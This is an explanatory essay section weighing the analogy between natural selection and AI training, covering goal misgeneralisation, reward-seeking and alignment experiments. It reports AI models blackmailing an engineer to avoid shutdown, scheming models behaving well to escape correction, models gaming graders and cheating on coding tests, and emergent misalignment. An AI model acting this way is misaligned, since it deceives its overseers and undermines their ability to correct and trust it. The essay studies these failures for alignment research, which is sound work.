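The argument about AI also needs its fourth premise, that training by gradient descent resembles natural selection in the respects that matter. There is a real mathematical resemblance. Suppose that the members of a population differ slightly in some traits w, that children take after their parents, and that the traits vary independently with the same small variance σ². If f(w) is the average number of offspring for an individual with traits w, one generation of selection shifts the population's average traits by about

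Δw ≈ σ²∇ ln f(w).

Gradient descent shifts a network's weights by −η∇L(w). Natural selection and gradient descent therefore both take small steps in the direction of steepest local improvement, which means more offspring for selection and less error for gradient descent.

But w stands for different things in the two formulas. In a neural network, it stands for the weights, which directly determine what the network does. In an animal, it ultimately stands for genes, which build a brain that then does its own learning. Many objections to the analogy start from this difference. Some count against the prediction of a sudden leap in AI capabilities, and others against the prediction that trained values will fail.

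### Genomes, brains and weights

The human genome has about 3 billion DNA letters. Each is one of four, which takes two bits to record, so the whole genome fits into about 750 megabytes. A common rough estimate for the human brain is 100 trillion connections between neurons. Recording just one bit per connection would take 12,500 gigabytes, nearly 17,000 times the size of the genome. Genes therefore can't specify a brain connection by connection, but they can supply a general plan, some rules for learning and a set of drives.

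A developer has no such restriction. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights, and gradient descent adjusts all of them directly. At two bytes each, the weights take up about 810 gigabytes, more than a thousand times the size of the human genome.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book by the founders of the AI company Mechanize, treats this difference as critical. It compares natural selection to training a procedure that then trains a network. Quirks in the final network that nobody could have predicted from the outer objective would be unsurprising. But they would be little evidence of how well developers can predict a network that they train directly, when they know both the objective and the data.

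This objection mainly weakens the claim about values. Developers can directly change the weights that make a model flatter users, whereas natural selection could only favour genes that made flattery a little less common in later generations.

The best reply is that the main problem was a change in conditions, not a lack of precise control. Selection could act only on the genome, but it still shaped human behaviour well enough for the conditions in which our ancestors lived. Gradient descent sets every weight of the maze program described earlier, and the program still learns to head for red objects instead of doors. Fine control helps developers correct the faults they can see in training, but it doesn't help them predict which faults will appear later.

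Yudkowsky and Soares agree that the difference is important but think it makes matters worse. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that the small genome helps to explain why people are kind. Our ancestors benefited from looking like good friends. A genome has no room for instructions for faking friendship in every situation, so genes that made people real friends were a simpler way to get the same result. People also had to seem honest before they were clever enough to work out when lying was safe. A large network has room for a huge number of separate patterns, so it could learn what an honest person would say in each case without becoming honest.

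This is a reasonable guess about human evolution, but a small genome isn't enough to make an animal kind. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves mention that lions routinely kill other lions' cubs. One critic points out that neural network training favours simple solutions for reasons unrelated to storage space.

Another objection is that if spare room encourages a network to store many shallow patterns instead of real honesty, it should also encourage shallow patterns instead of real skill. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that this was true of models in 2024. Llama 3.1 405B, which they describe as an enormous collection of fairly shallow patterns, has 126 layers that each perform about four operations in sequence, so it takes only about 500 steps in a row to produce each word or part of a word. If its skills are that shallow, they should break down in new conditions along with its values, but Yudkowsky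 and Soares predict that only values will break down. They add that the models of 2025 already seemed less shallow. But if training can deepen a model's skills, they need another reason to think it won't deepen its honesty, and they still rely on the claim that the world corrects mistaken beliefs but not mistaken values.

### Could the human leap happen again?

The gap between the genome and the brain also matters for capabilities. On Pope's estimate, a brain makes about a billion updates for each one that selection makes, and human progress took off once culture let the results accumulate. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that an AI developer would have to do three things to cause a leap in the same way:

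1. deliberately build a learner inside the training process whose own training signal makes no mention of human values;
2. give this inner learner billions of times more optimisation power than the outer process;
3. let it run freely, without supervision or intervention from the outer process.

Pope thinks this would be a terrible plan even for someone who cared only about capabilities. One well-known method with nested training loops used 10 to 40 times as much computing power in the inner loop as in the outer one, but researchers later got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner loop. Developers generally do better by using their computing power for one large training run.

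Pope illustrates the point with an imaginary carmaker, EVO-Inc., whose cars sometimes explode because the "insane space clowns" who run the company use landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers might still have problems with fuel tanks, but they would learn nothing about them from EVO-Inc. In Pope's view, human evolution is just as uninformative about AI, because the leap in human evolution came from a mistake that no sane developer would repeat.

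Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, thinks these conditions are far too strict. He argues that an inner learner could arise without anyone intending it, and that it would need only enough optimisation power to get ahead in the areas that matter, not billions of times more. Supervision could also exist and still fail. For example, reproduction has always constrained culture to some extent, since celibate movements tend to stay small, but it hasn't kept culture aligned with fitness. Mowshowitz adds that if the world's leading carmaker did use landmines as hubcaps, that would be alarming evidence about how companies make decisions.

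Pope replied that the three conditions describe how to repeat the human leap by the same mechanism, not every way an AI system's values could go wrong. This answers much of the criticism but also limits what the conditions can show. Pope accepts that AI capabilities could still rise quickly if AI systems did AI research or gathered their own training data, but expects such a rise to be less abrupt than the human one.

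Steven Byrnes raises a different objection. He thinks Pope's account concentrates on how people pass on ideas and neglects two other things science requires, judging which ideas make sense and continuing to build on the good ones. AI systems that acquire good judgement in a field might therefore improve very quickly, even if they had access to all the relevant human knowledge from the start.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about how surprising the human leap was. Suppose someone gives a 50 per cent chance to the hypothesis that learning systems in general are prone to sudden leaps, and that a human leap was certain if the hypothesis is true. If a human leap had only a 5 per cent chance otherwise, then learning that it happened raises the probability of the hypothesis to

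1 / (1 + 0.05) ≈ 95 per cent.

If the peculiarities of evolution made a human leap 95 per cent likely anyway, the probability rises only to

1 / (1 + 0.95) ≈ 51 per cent.

Pope thinks Soares holds something like the first view, while Pope himself holds something like the second. Mowshowitz argues that the human leap must count as evidence, because people would have been reassured if humans had advanced steadily over millions of years while consciously pursuing genetic fitness. His logic is sound, but the second calculation shows that the evidence may be extremely weak. Which calculation is closer to the truth depends on why culture took off, and nobody understands that well enough to dismiss the human case as confidently as Pope does.

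### Long reasoning as an inner loop

Pope wrote in April 2023, before developers routinely rewarded models for long chains of reasoning. In this kind of training, a model may write thousands of words about a hard problem, trying and abandoning ideas, before it receives a reward. This somewhat resembles a lifetime of learning followed by a single act of selection, and one of Pope's readers asked whether it meets the three conditions.

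Gradient training somewhat resembles natural selection when the reward depends only on whether the final answer is right. Such a reward carries at most one bit of information per attempt, and Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that natural selection conveys a handful of bits per generation. In pre-training, by contrast, every word of the text provides some correction.

But long reasoning restores only part of the inner loop. The model's weights stay fixed while it reasons, so it doesn't make billions of lasting changes to itself. It also begins every attempt with the knowledge it gained in pre-training, including what people value, whereas each newborn child starts learning again. And developers can reward or penalise the reasoning itself, while natural selection couldn't act directly on anyone's thoughts. Developers could lose this last advantage if training pushes a model towards reasoning that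 people can't read, because they may end up judging only the results, which are all that selection acts on. Training would also resemble human evolution more closely if one attempt's discoveries passed to the next through saved notes or through models that learn from other models.

### Was anyone trained in the Pleistocene?

Pope objects to the usual view of modern people as old systems in a new environment, because nobody alive today was trained in the Pleistocene. Each person's brain starts learning early in life and keeps adjusting to the rewards and sensations around it. Comparing ancient foragers with modern office workers therefore means comparing two training runs on different data. If someone trained one copy of an untrained network on chess and another on Go, we wouldn't say that the chess network had failed to generalise.

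This objection is about values, not how fast capabilities will rise. If it is right, contraception isn't an example of a trained system misbehaving after its conditions changed. That would remove the most famous reason for thinking that AI systems won't keep their values when their conditions change, though it wouldn't show that they will.

Mowshowitz doesn't find this comforting. If values depend so heavily on the details of training, he argues, they should keep changing as developers train more capable systems on new data and with new methods. Pope found this reply baffling, since a system's values have to come from its training, and developers influence them by choosing the data and the conditions. Both have a point, because the dependence gives developers control, but only to the extent that they know which data will produce which values.

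Pope's objection also doesn't cover everything in the human case, because modern people still inherit drives that selection shaped in older environments. The pleasure people take in sweetness comes from the genome, and it had barely changed when sugar became cheap. The closest counterpart in AI is the reward signal, not the finished model. A reward that worked well in one training run may therefore do harm in a later one. For example, users' approval may be a fair measure of helpfulness while a model is too weak to manipulate them, but a poor one once it can.

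A chatbot whose weights stay fixed after release is trained in one environment and used in another. The history of the human species provides little evidence about such systems. A study of which values individual adults keep through a large change, such as emigration, would be a better comparison.

### Learning the concept before the motive

Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, but language models learn about the values their developers want them to have. Carlsmith points out in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that models learn concepts such as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty in pre-training, so later training can attach motives to concepts they already have.

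Developers seem to do this with some success. Models trained to help people in distress can recognise that a user has an irrational belief, and often question it gently as a result. Chatbots that encourage a delusion, as in the cases mentioned earlier, may still have recognised it. Developers also train models to be pleasant company, and agreeing with people is one way to be pleasant.

This is one of the strongest objections to the analogy for values, though it doesn't bear directly on capability leaps. Carlsmith acknowledges that it isn't decisive, because a system can know what honesty is without caring about it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare a language model to someone shut in a box and told to predict conversations between aliens. With enough practice, this person might predict very well what a drunk alien would say, but wouldn't become drunk. Similarly, a model can imitate a loyal friend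 without being loyal. The example of counting grandchildren also suggests that even a useful concept doesn't automatically become a powerful motive.

Understanding the training target can even be dangerous. *Scheming AIs* (2023) considers three kinds of people who might do well under selection once they understood evolution. Some would value genetic fitness for its own sake, and others would value something close to it, such as having as many children as possible. The rest would pursue fitness only to gain power for their own long-term goals, and would look as successful as the others for as long as the strategy suited them. Nobody in the Pleistocene could have done this, but an AI system that understands its training could behave well to avoid correction. *Scheming AIs* says the comparison is loose, partly because selection acts on genomes instead of values and partly because people have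 no equivalent of a future chance to escape.

Carlsmith doubts that AI motives need to be very human. Image classifiers make mistakes that no person would, such as misidentifying a doctored picture, and can still be reliable enough to use. An AI system with odd motives may likewise be safe if it consistently refuses to seize power or resist correction. On this view, developers need good behaviour only in the dangerous situations a system meets, which is easier than giving it values that would remain good under any amount of power. Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when the essay appeared, still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on such refusals from systems smarter than people.

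### Foxes, dogs and foresight

Developers can look ahead, inspect their results and change what they select for, none of which is possible in natural selection. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, therefore thinks animal breeding is a better analogy for AI training than natural selection is. He thinks people bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would probably be friendly in the whole range of situations that humans now face. If the cleverest of them continued the breeding programme carefully, he thinks it might not break down until abilities were far beyond ours.

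The best-known breeding experiment of this kind began in Siberia in 1959, when the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev started breeding silver foxes for tameness. In each generation, his team mated the foxes that were calmest around people. Within about six generations, some pups whined for attention and licked the experimenters' hands. The team also bred a separate line for aggression, and those foxes became fiercer, so the result depended on which trait the team selected.

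Dogs are a much older example. They have smaller adrenal glands and lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves, and many breeds rarely attack people unprovoked. Gradient descent should be more efficient than breeding, because breeders must wait for a useful variation to appear, while developers can adjust every weight after each batch of examples. Developers can also choose examples that separate the goal they want from goals that resemble it. In the maze, for instance, they could paint some of the doors blue.

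*My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope's response to an interview with Yudkowsky, makes a similar point about ice cream. Selection couldn't act against an excessive liking for ice cream before ice cream existed, but developers can anticipate a kind of bad behaviour and penalise it in training. One critic of Pope asked how this would work when the reward itself is faulty. Eating ice cream gives pleasure, which strengthens the habit, and nothing in the reward system registers a mistake. If a model's reward is faulty in the same way, developers have to notice the mistake themselves.

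A member of MIRI's staff, writing in a personal capacity, has answered the breeding analogy with the example of tigers. Tigers look bright orange to humans, but their prey have trouble telling orange from green, so nothing selected against the colour. In the same way, developers can select only for what they measure, and a system may become very strange in other respects. Breeders who selected bulldogs and pugs for their faces also gave them unwanted breathing problems. Some of the tame foxes had floppy ears and white patches, which nobody had selected for, although the original animals came from fur farms and may already have carried some of these traits.

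A critic replied that it is misleading to stress how many strange systems could pass the same tests, because neural networks tend to learn simple rules that fit their data. In that case, the main danger is that the data favours the wrong simple rule. The MIRI employee agreed that this tendency is real but doubted it is strong enough to solve the problem. The maze example partly supports this doubt, since "go to the red thing" is at least as simple as "go to the door".

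The comparison with breeding is much fairer to developers than the comparison with natural selection. However, neither foxes nor dogs became vastly more intelligent as they became tame, so they show that people can shape an animal's attitude to humans, but not that the attitude would survive a great increase in ability. Christiano's breeding programme addresses that question, but it is only a thought experiment.

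Foresight could also help with sudden leaps, if developers have time to use it. Barnett and colleagues argue that AI systems will pass through many intermediate levels of power, like that of Microsoft, which is hard to shut down but can't take over the world. Developers could observe and correct problems at each level, as engineers did with cars and aeroplanes. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that there is still a crucial gap between systems too weak to overpower humanity and systems strong enough to do so. In their view, every safety method has to work the first time it is used on the stronger systems. Gradual progress makes it easier for developers to approach that gap carefully, but practice with weaker systems helps only if its lessons still apply to stronger ones.

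The main differences affect the argument as follows:

| Difference | Effect on the claim about leaps | Effect on the claim about values | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent edits the network itself | Weakens it, if AI systems have no powerful inner loop | Weakens it somewhat | Control during training doesn't settle behaviour in new conditions |
| Modern people are freshly trained | None | Removes the standard example | The drives themselves are old, and reward signals may fail as they did |
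| Models learn human concepts first | Little | Weakens it considerably | Knowing a value is different from holding it |
| Developers can foresee and correct | Weakens it if progress is gradual | Weakens it considerably | Developers correct only the faults they notice |

### Byrnes's designer

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is too unlike AI development to support detailed predictions, but he offers another analogy that keeps some of the warning. In it, the programmers are represented by an imaginary demigod called Ev, the designer mentioned earlier who leaves early humans alone for 100,000 years. The human genome corresponds to the programmers' code, a person's lifetime of learning corresponds to training, and an adult corresponds to a trained AI system that keeps learning.

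Ev wants people to behave in ways that serve their genetic fitness. She designs a learning system for the brain, then writes the innate drives that will guide it. She makes injury painful, and she makes sweetness pleasant, especially to someone who is hungry, because sugar is valuable food. She tests groups of people in Africa, adjusts the design until they do well, and leaves.

When Ev returns, people still have every drive she gave them, but she could hardly have predicted what they do with them. Some cover themselves in tattoos, raise puppies, talk to virtual friends or take fentanyl. In Byrnes's view, many of these inventions satisfy the old drives more directly than anything in Ev's tests. Some of the wasps and trees she designed have surprised her too, but usually because the climate changed or a new species arrived, whereas people created most of their new conditions themselves.

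This story avoids several of the objections to the natural selection analogy. Ev has foresight, tests her work and designs the learning system deliberately, but she still doesn't get what she expected. The story therefore supports the claim that developers will be surprised better than the original analogy does. It also keeps the link between capabilities and values, because people's own inventions create the conditions in which their drives misfire.

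But a surprise isn't necessarily a disaster. If people one day replaced DNA with a sturdier molecule, Ev would be horrified if she wanted descendants made of DNA, but might be delighted if she wanted descendants of any kind. Byrnes points out that there is no right answer about what she wanted, because she is fictional and many different aims would have led her to the same design. Real developers do have particular aims, so they would need to know which surprises to expect before they could judge how bad those surprises would be.

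The people Ev designs also don't start by reading a vast library about what she wants, so the story fits a system that learns mainly from programmed rewards much better than it fits a language model. Developers can also keep supervising their systems, which Ev didn't do. But Byrnes doubts that more thorough testing before release would be enough to prevent a surprise like hers, because nobody can test a system's reactions to ideas it hasn't had yet.

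### Learning within a lifetime

A child may be a better model for a neural network than a species is, if what matters is how the system learns. Brains and networks both learn partly by predicting what comes next and partly from reward, and in both, learning changes the connections that produce behaviour. *One very crucial advantage we have over evolution*, a contribution to the same debate, compares evolution to the whole field of machine learning research, which slowly revises its training methods. In this comparison, a single training run corresponds to one person's life, the developers' reward signal to the person's innate reward system, and the model's values to the person's values.

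Barnett and colleagues think this comparison undermines the claim that developers don't get what they train for. A child who grows up where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably come to think so too. Upbringing shapes values strongly, as the spread of fairness norms and religious vocations suggests. But children may learn values unusually well, because selection seems to have prepared them to learn from other people and they already share most of their teachers' drives. An AI system inherits neither that preparation nor those drives, though pre-training on human text may supply part of what is missing.

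The comparison still leaves a gap between reward and values. Cocaine would strongly stimulate most people's reward systems, yet most people who have never tried it don't want to. Their rewards helped them learn to value their health, work and families, but these are not the same thing as reward. *One very crucial advantage we have over evolution* predicts a similar gap in AI systems, between what they value and what would earn the highest score in training. This is partly good news, because a system that cared only about its score might seize control of the scoring. But it also means that choosing the right reward won't guarantee the right values.

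Developers have one advantage over parents, which is that they can decide what to reward, as breeders do. The brain's innate reward system often works against a good upbringing, since people can enjoy bullying, cheating and revenge. Parents can punish these things, but they can't stop them from being enjoyable. Developers might therefore train a model to behave better than most people.

Human learning is a better guide than natural selection to how training shapes values, and it gives a more hopeful picture. People's values are usually recognisably related to their upbringing, but rewards alone don't determine them. Parents who reward good marks may raise a child who loves learning, one who loves praise or one who copies other people's homework. If all three get the same marks, their parents will need other evidence to tell what each child values.

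## What do experiments on AI systems show?

Researchers can test directly how trained values behave, as well as inferring it from breeding programmes and childhoods. They can train an AI system, change its conditions and observe what it does. If the argument from human evolution is right, the system's capabilities should survive the change better than its goals or values.

### The network that ran past the coin

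The best-known test uses a simple video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network on levels that always had the coin at the right-hand end, then tested it with the coin in random places. The network still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralisation when a system keeps its capabilities in new conditions but pursues a different goal from the one it was rewarded for in training.

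*CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the game, reported that a player that ignores coins still touches 55.5 per cent of them by accident. An ordinary trained network did only 3.6 percentage points better, perhaps only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues also built something close to the imaginary maze with red doors. They trained a network to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. In another of their games, which is more like the human case, the network needed keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting them was always worthwhile. When keys later outnumbered chests by two to one, the network routinely collected them all before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. It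 had come to pursue keys for their own sake rather than as a means to the reward, as people do with sweet tastes.

These experiments prove that capabilities can generalise while goals don't, but they can't show how often this happens. Moving the coin changes what the network should aim for but nothing its skills depend on. If the researchers had kept the coin at the end and changed how the character jumps, the skills would probably have failed while the goal stayed the same.

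The failure was also easy to prevent. When 2 per cent of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the network became much better at pursuing coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that a network trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to go for coins wherever they were. But developers have to know what to vary, and making the system more capable may not help. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that a system that gets better at predicting the results of its actions will make fewer clumsy mistakes, but if its goal is wrong, it will also pursue that goal more competently.

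### Guessing what a user cares about

Language models face a similar ambiguity when they learn about people from examples. Suppose someone always chooses doctors who take time to explain the treatment, and these doctors all work in family medicine. An AI assistant could conclude that this person values good explanations or prefers family doctors.

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on thousands of artificial cases. Each prompt described between 5 and 40 choices by one user. For example, the user might always prefer an AI tool that was formal and avoided harm to one that was informal and fair. The model then had to predict whether the user would choose an informal tool that avoided harm or a formal one that was fair. Across all the cases, the models chose the option that matched the user's value (here, avoiding harm) only 30 per cent of the time,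 and otherwise chose the one that matched the superficial feature (here, formality).

More examples made almost no difference, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. When Ashkinaze and colleagues told the models to look for the deeper value, the rate rose to 33 per cent. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 25 per cent, apparently because their reasoning often mentioned the superficial features.

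The benchmark is weak evidence about trained values, because nobody trained these models to hold the values in question. It tests whether a model can work out someone else's values from a few examples in a prompt, which is a capability. The examples also fit both explanations equally well, so there is no strictly correct answer. For example, a person who always picks formal assistants may simply like formality. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

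The result qualifies the hopeful point that language models already understand human values. When Ashkinaze and colleagues told the models which values were involved, the models could match those values to the options very accurately. They had the concepts but didn't readily use them to explain a user's choices. A system that learns from people's choices could therefore learn the wrong lesson even if it understands values well.

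### Training one value at a time

A more direct approach is to train a value into a model and see what else changes. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) took 66 values from the constitution that Anthropic, an AI company, wrote for its model Claude, such as giving honest feedback on creative work and preferring reversible actions to irreversible ones. They trained separate copies of four open models on 49 of these values, one value per copy, using two training methods. They then tested the copies on 11,188 dilemmas in which two of the 66 values called for different actions.

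If a model acts on some value in a share a of the relevant dilemmas before training and a share a′ afterwards, its score for that value is

(a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the share rose, and (a′ − a) / a if it fell.

A rise from 60 to 80 per cent scores 0.5, because it closes half of the gap to 100 per cent, and a fall from 60 to 30 per cent scores −0.5. The trained values carried over to the dilemmas, which were unlike most of the training examples. But training on one value also changed how often the models acted on others, and it was hard to predict which values would be affected.

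The similarity between two values' descriptions barely predicted how much training on one value affected the other, with a correlation of only 0.05. Liu and colleagues predicted these effects much better by comparing the patterns of activity inside a model when it gave answers that supported or opposed each value. The best methods of this kind reached a correlation of 0.45, out of a possible maximum of about 0.89.

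This is a problem for developers because they write their aims in words. A model may connect two values that look unrelated as written, and training on a good value can have bad side effects. Liu and colleagues cite a study by Lujain Ibrahim and others in which training models to be warmer made them more sycophantic and less accurate. But activity inside a model predicts some of these effects, so developers could look for them before training. Liu's team also trained a model on 64 sets of six values. The model held to its values better under pressure when the six were similar in its internal activity, so a coherent set of values may also be more robust.

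### When a narrow lesson spreads

Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in many unrelated ways, a side effect called emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025, after training models to write code with security flaws. Liu and colleagues describe the resulting models as egregiously misaligned. Models trained this way may give harmful advice or deceive people.

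A common explanation is that models learn from human text to play many kinds of character, and that examples of sabotage make them act like a character who would commit it. Researchers later found that models that learn to cheat on coding tests can also become misaligned more broadly. One partial remedy is to tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this case, so that it doesn't learn to see itself as defying its developers.

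Emergent misalignment and the CoinRun result are nearly opposite failures. The CoinRun network never learned the intended goal, whereas the coding models learned something very general from narrow training and applied it in conversations unrelated to code. The coding models' behaviour is evidence against the idea that trained values are usually too shallow to survive a distribution shift. It suggests that values can generalise strongly, but the ones that do may not be the ones developers intended.

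Training can also spread a trait that no example was meant to teach. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with an equation from evolutionary biology. Let s be how much of some trait an answer shows, and let ω be the factor by which a training step changes the probability of that answer. If answers keep the same trait score, the average level T of the trait changes by

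ΔT = Cov(ω, s),

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. This is the Price equation, and it also describes Sotala's moths. There, s is 1 for a light copy of the gene and 0 for a dark one, and ω is 45/40 = 1.125 for light copies. The covariance is 0.60 × 1.125 − 0.60 = 0.075, which is exactly the rise in the light variant's share from 60 to 67.5 per cent.

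The equation applies regardless of why the trait and the reward go together. Soubki and colleagues gave a small model multiple-choice arithmetic questions along with another person's suggested answer, and rewarded it only for being right. When the suggestions were right at least half the time in training, the model ended up following nearly every wrong suggestion in later tests. With four options, a suggestion that is right half the time is more accurate than a guess, so the model may simply have found the suggestions more reliable than its own arithmetic. Even so, training that rewarded only accuracy produced a habit of deferring to whatever the user passed on.

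### Learning to please the grader

Some traits earn rewards in almost any kind of training. One is reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader, whether a person or a program, will reward and then producing it. A reward-seeking model will score well on coding, mathematics and tests of good behaviour, and in training it can look exactly like a model that is doing what the developers intended.

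*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell them apart. The researchers, from OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, took versions of OpenAI's o3 model that had no safety training, from different stages of its reinforcement learning. For each stage, they trained one copy on invented articles and memos in which the grader rewarded finishing a task at all costs while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, and another copy on documents that reversed these preferences. They didn't put this information in a prompt because that might have made the model suspect a test.

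Each copy then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task. These are the shares that broke the promise:

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The model's beliefs about the grader made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points late in training. The researchers found a similar trend with trivial choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. During training, the model increasingly followed the grader's preferences rather than users' preferences, those of OpenAI's leaders or European Union law, while its preferences among those three changed much less. In a separate experiment, training gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to cheat on tests raised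 its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

This is the closest any of these experiments comes to the predicted pattern, since the training was meant to improve the model's capabilities and also changed its reason for behaving well. The late version could behave very honestly, but mainly when it thought honesty would score well. The effect may not be universal. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) tried to replicate it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow, or something about o3's training may be unusual. Højmark and colleagues also tested almost only coding tasks, and safety training might have changed the result.

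Reward-seeking may spread because the habit of working out what the grader rewards is useful in every training environment, so training keeps reinforcing it. A trick that works in only one environment is reinforced only there. *Physics of RL*, an essay based on a simple mathematical model, finds that reward-seeking can become dominant even if it starts out very rare, provided that the training is varied enough. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a way to measure the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. Its framework also predicts that more varied training, with the same total computing power, favours strategies that work across many environments.

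If this is right, developers may need variety in training to teach the right goal in each task, but the same variety could teach the model that every task has a grader. Variety corrected the CoinRun network because it exposed the difference between the coin and the end of the level. It can't expose reward-seeking in the same way, because a system that correctly guesses what each grader will reward earns the reward every time.

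### Values that carried a long way

There is also good evidence that trained values can hold in conditions very unlike those of training. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies, including its own Claude 4 models, sometimes took drastic actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attributed Claude's behaviour mainly to a gap in its safety training. Nearly all of that training was on ordinary chats, but people were starting to use models as agents, which act on their own through tools such as email. In these agentic dilemmas, Claude seemed to treat the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and do what AIs do in such stories. It behaved worse when the AI in the scenario wasn't called Claude.

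This isn't a fair comparison of abilities with values, although the result appears to match what Yudkowsky and Soares would predict. Developers train models to use tools, so Claude had probably been trained in the abilities it needed here, while its safety training had hardly covered tool use.

Kutasov and colleagues then tried to close the gap with further training. They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three kinds of dilemma, involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The amount of training text is measured in tokens (words or parts of words).

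| Further training | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples that also explain the AI's ethical reasons | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More examples with reasons | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Chats that advise users on the users' own dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

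The most surprising result is in the last row. In those chats the person faced the dilemma and the AI only had to give good advice, yet training on them worked as well as 28 times as much training on cases that closely resembled the test. It also led to better results on a broader audit of the model's behaviour. The quality of the advice was essential. Without the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit its constitution, misbehaviour went back up to 19 per cent.

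In another set of experiments, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, on cases like the test. It almost stopped blackmailing people, but it misbehaved much more often than later models did in situations far from that training. Training a model to pass one test can therefore hide a problem without solving it.

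In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) also found broad improvements after rewarding models for traits that benefit people in realistic scenarios. The models' behaviour improved on dozens of benchmarks, including some outside the areas used in training, and the gains lasted when users tried to undermine them. Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated the experiment with open models in *Beneficial Trait RL*. They got the same result on gpt-oss-20b but much weaker results on other models. They suspect that their training data wasn't good enough to improve the newer models, which also had less room for improvement.

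What a model has read before may determine what it learns from such training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) had two models read different documents about how they were supposed to behave, then gave both the same training in good behaviour. The models ended up with different values. An example of good behaviour can illustrate many principles, just as reaching the end of a CoinRun level can satisfy several goals, and the documents seem to determine which principle the model learns from it.

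This research gives some support to the hope that models can attach motives to concepts they already have. A CoinRun network starts with no idea of what a coin is for, whereas Claude had read a great deal about ethics. Giving Claude reasons worked much better than giving it examples alone. The main limitation is that all these tests are short and involve models that people can still supervise. Kutasov and colleagues say that their audits can't rule out cases where Claude would take catastrophic action on its own, and that they don't know whether the methods will keep working as models become more capable.

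### Does later training undo earlier values?

The hardest test of a trained value is long training for something else. If reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding weakened a model's good behaviour while making it more capable, that would closely resemble a small version of the sharp left turn.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026), by Cameron Tice and colleagues, cites evidence that language models tend to revert towards what they learned in pre-training when developers train them on something else, which is a reason to expect early values to last. Pre-training text contains a lot of discussion about dangerous AI, so models might learn to expect AIs to misbehave, and then misbehave themselves. The team gave some models extra documents about well-behaved AIs and others extra documents about badly behaved ones. The first group chose the better action in about 75 per cent of test questions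 and the second in about 60 per cent.

Tomek Korbak and colleagues then tried this on a larger scale in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026). They started from a pre-trained model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AIs making good choices, a second on the same number about AIs making bad ones, and a third on neither. They then trained all three with reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training. The three were about equally capable afterwards, with similar scores on hard science questions and programming problems.

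How much their values differed depended on the test:

- On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies came out in the expected order, though the differences were smaller than Tice's team had found.
- In realistic chats, the copy that had read about bad AIs mostly behaved as well as the one that had read about good AIs. Both did at least as well as the copy that had read neither, and sometimes much better.
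- When the models worked as agents, with chances to break rules secretly or cheat on impossible coding tasks, there was no significant difference between the three on average.

This is one of the few experiments to measure both capabilities and values in the same systems after further training, and its results go against the simplest version of both views. The effects of the documents faded with distance from them, as pessimists would expect. But reinforcement learning on capabilities didn't make the models worse overall, and their behaviour improved during that training on every chat test except one about blackmail. The odd benefit of training on documents about bad AIs may come from making a model more aware of alignment in general, whatever the documents' message. The OpenAI researchers warn that 340 million tokens may have been too few to matter, and that documents placed earlier in training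 might have a more lasting effect.

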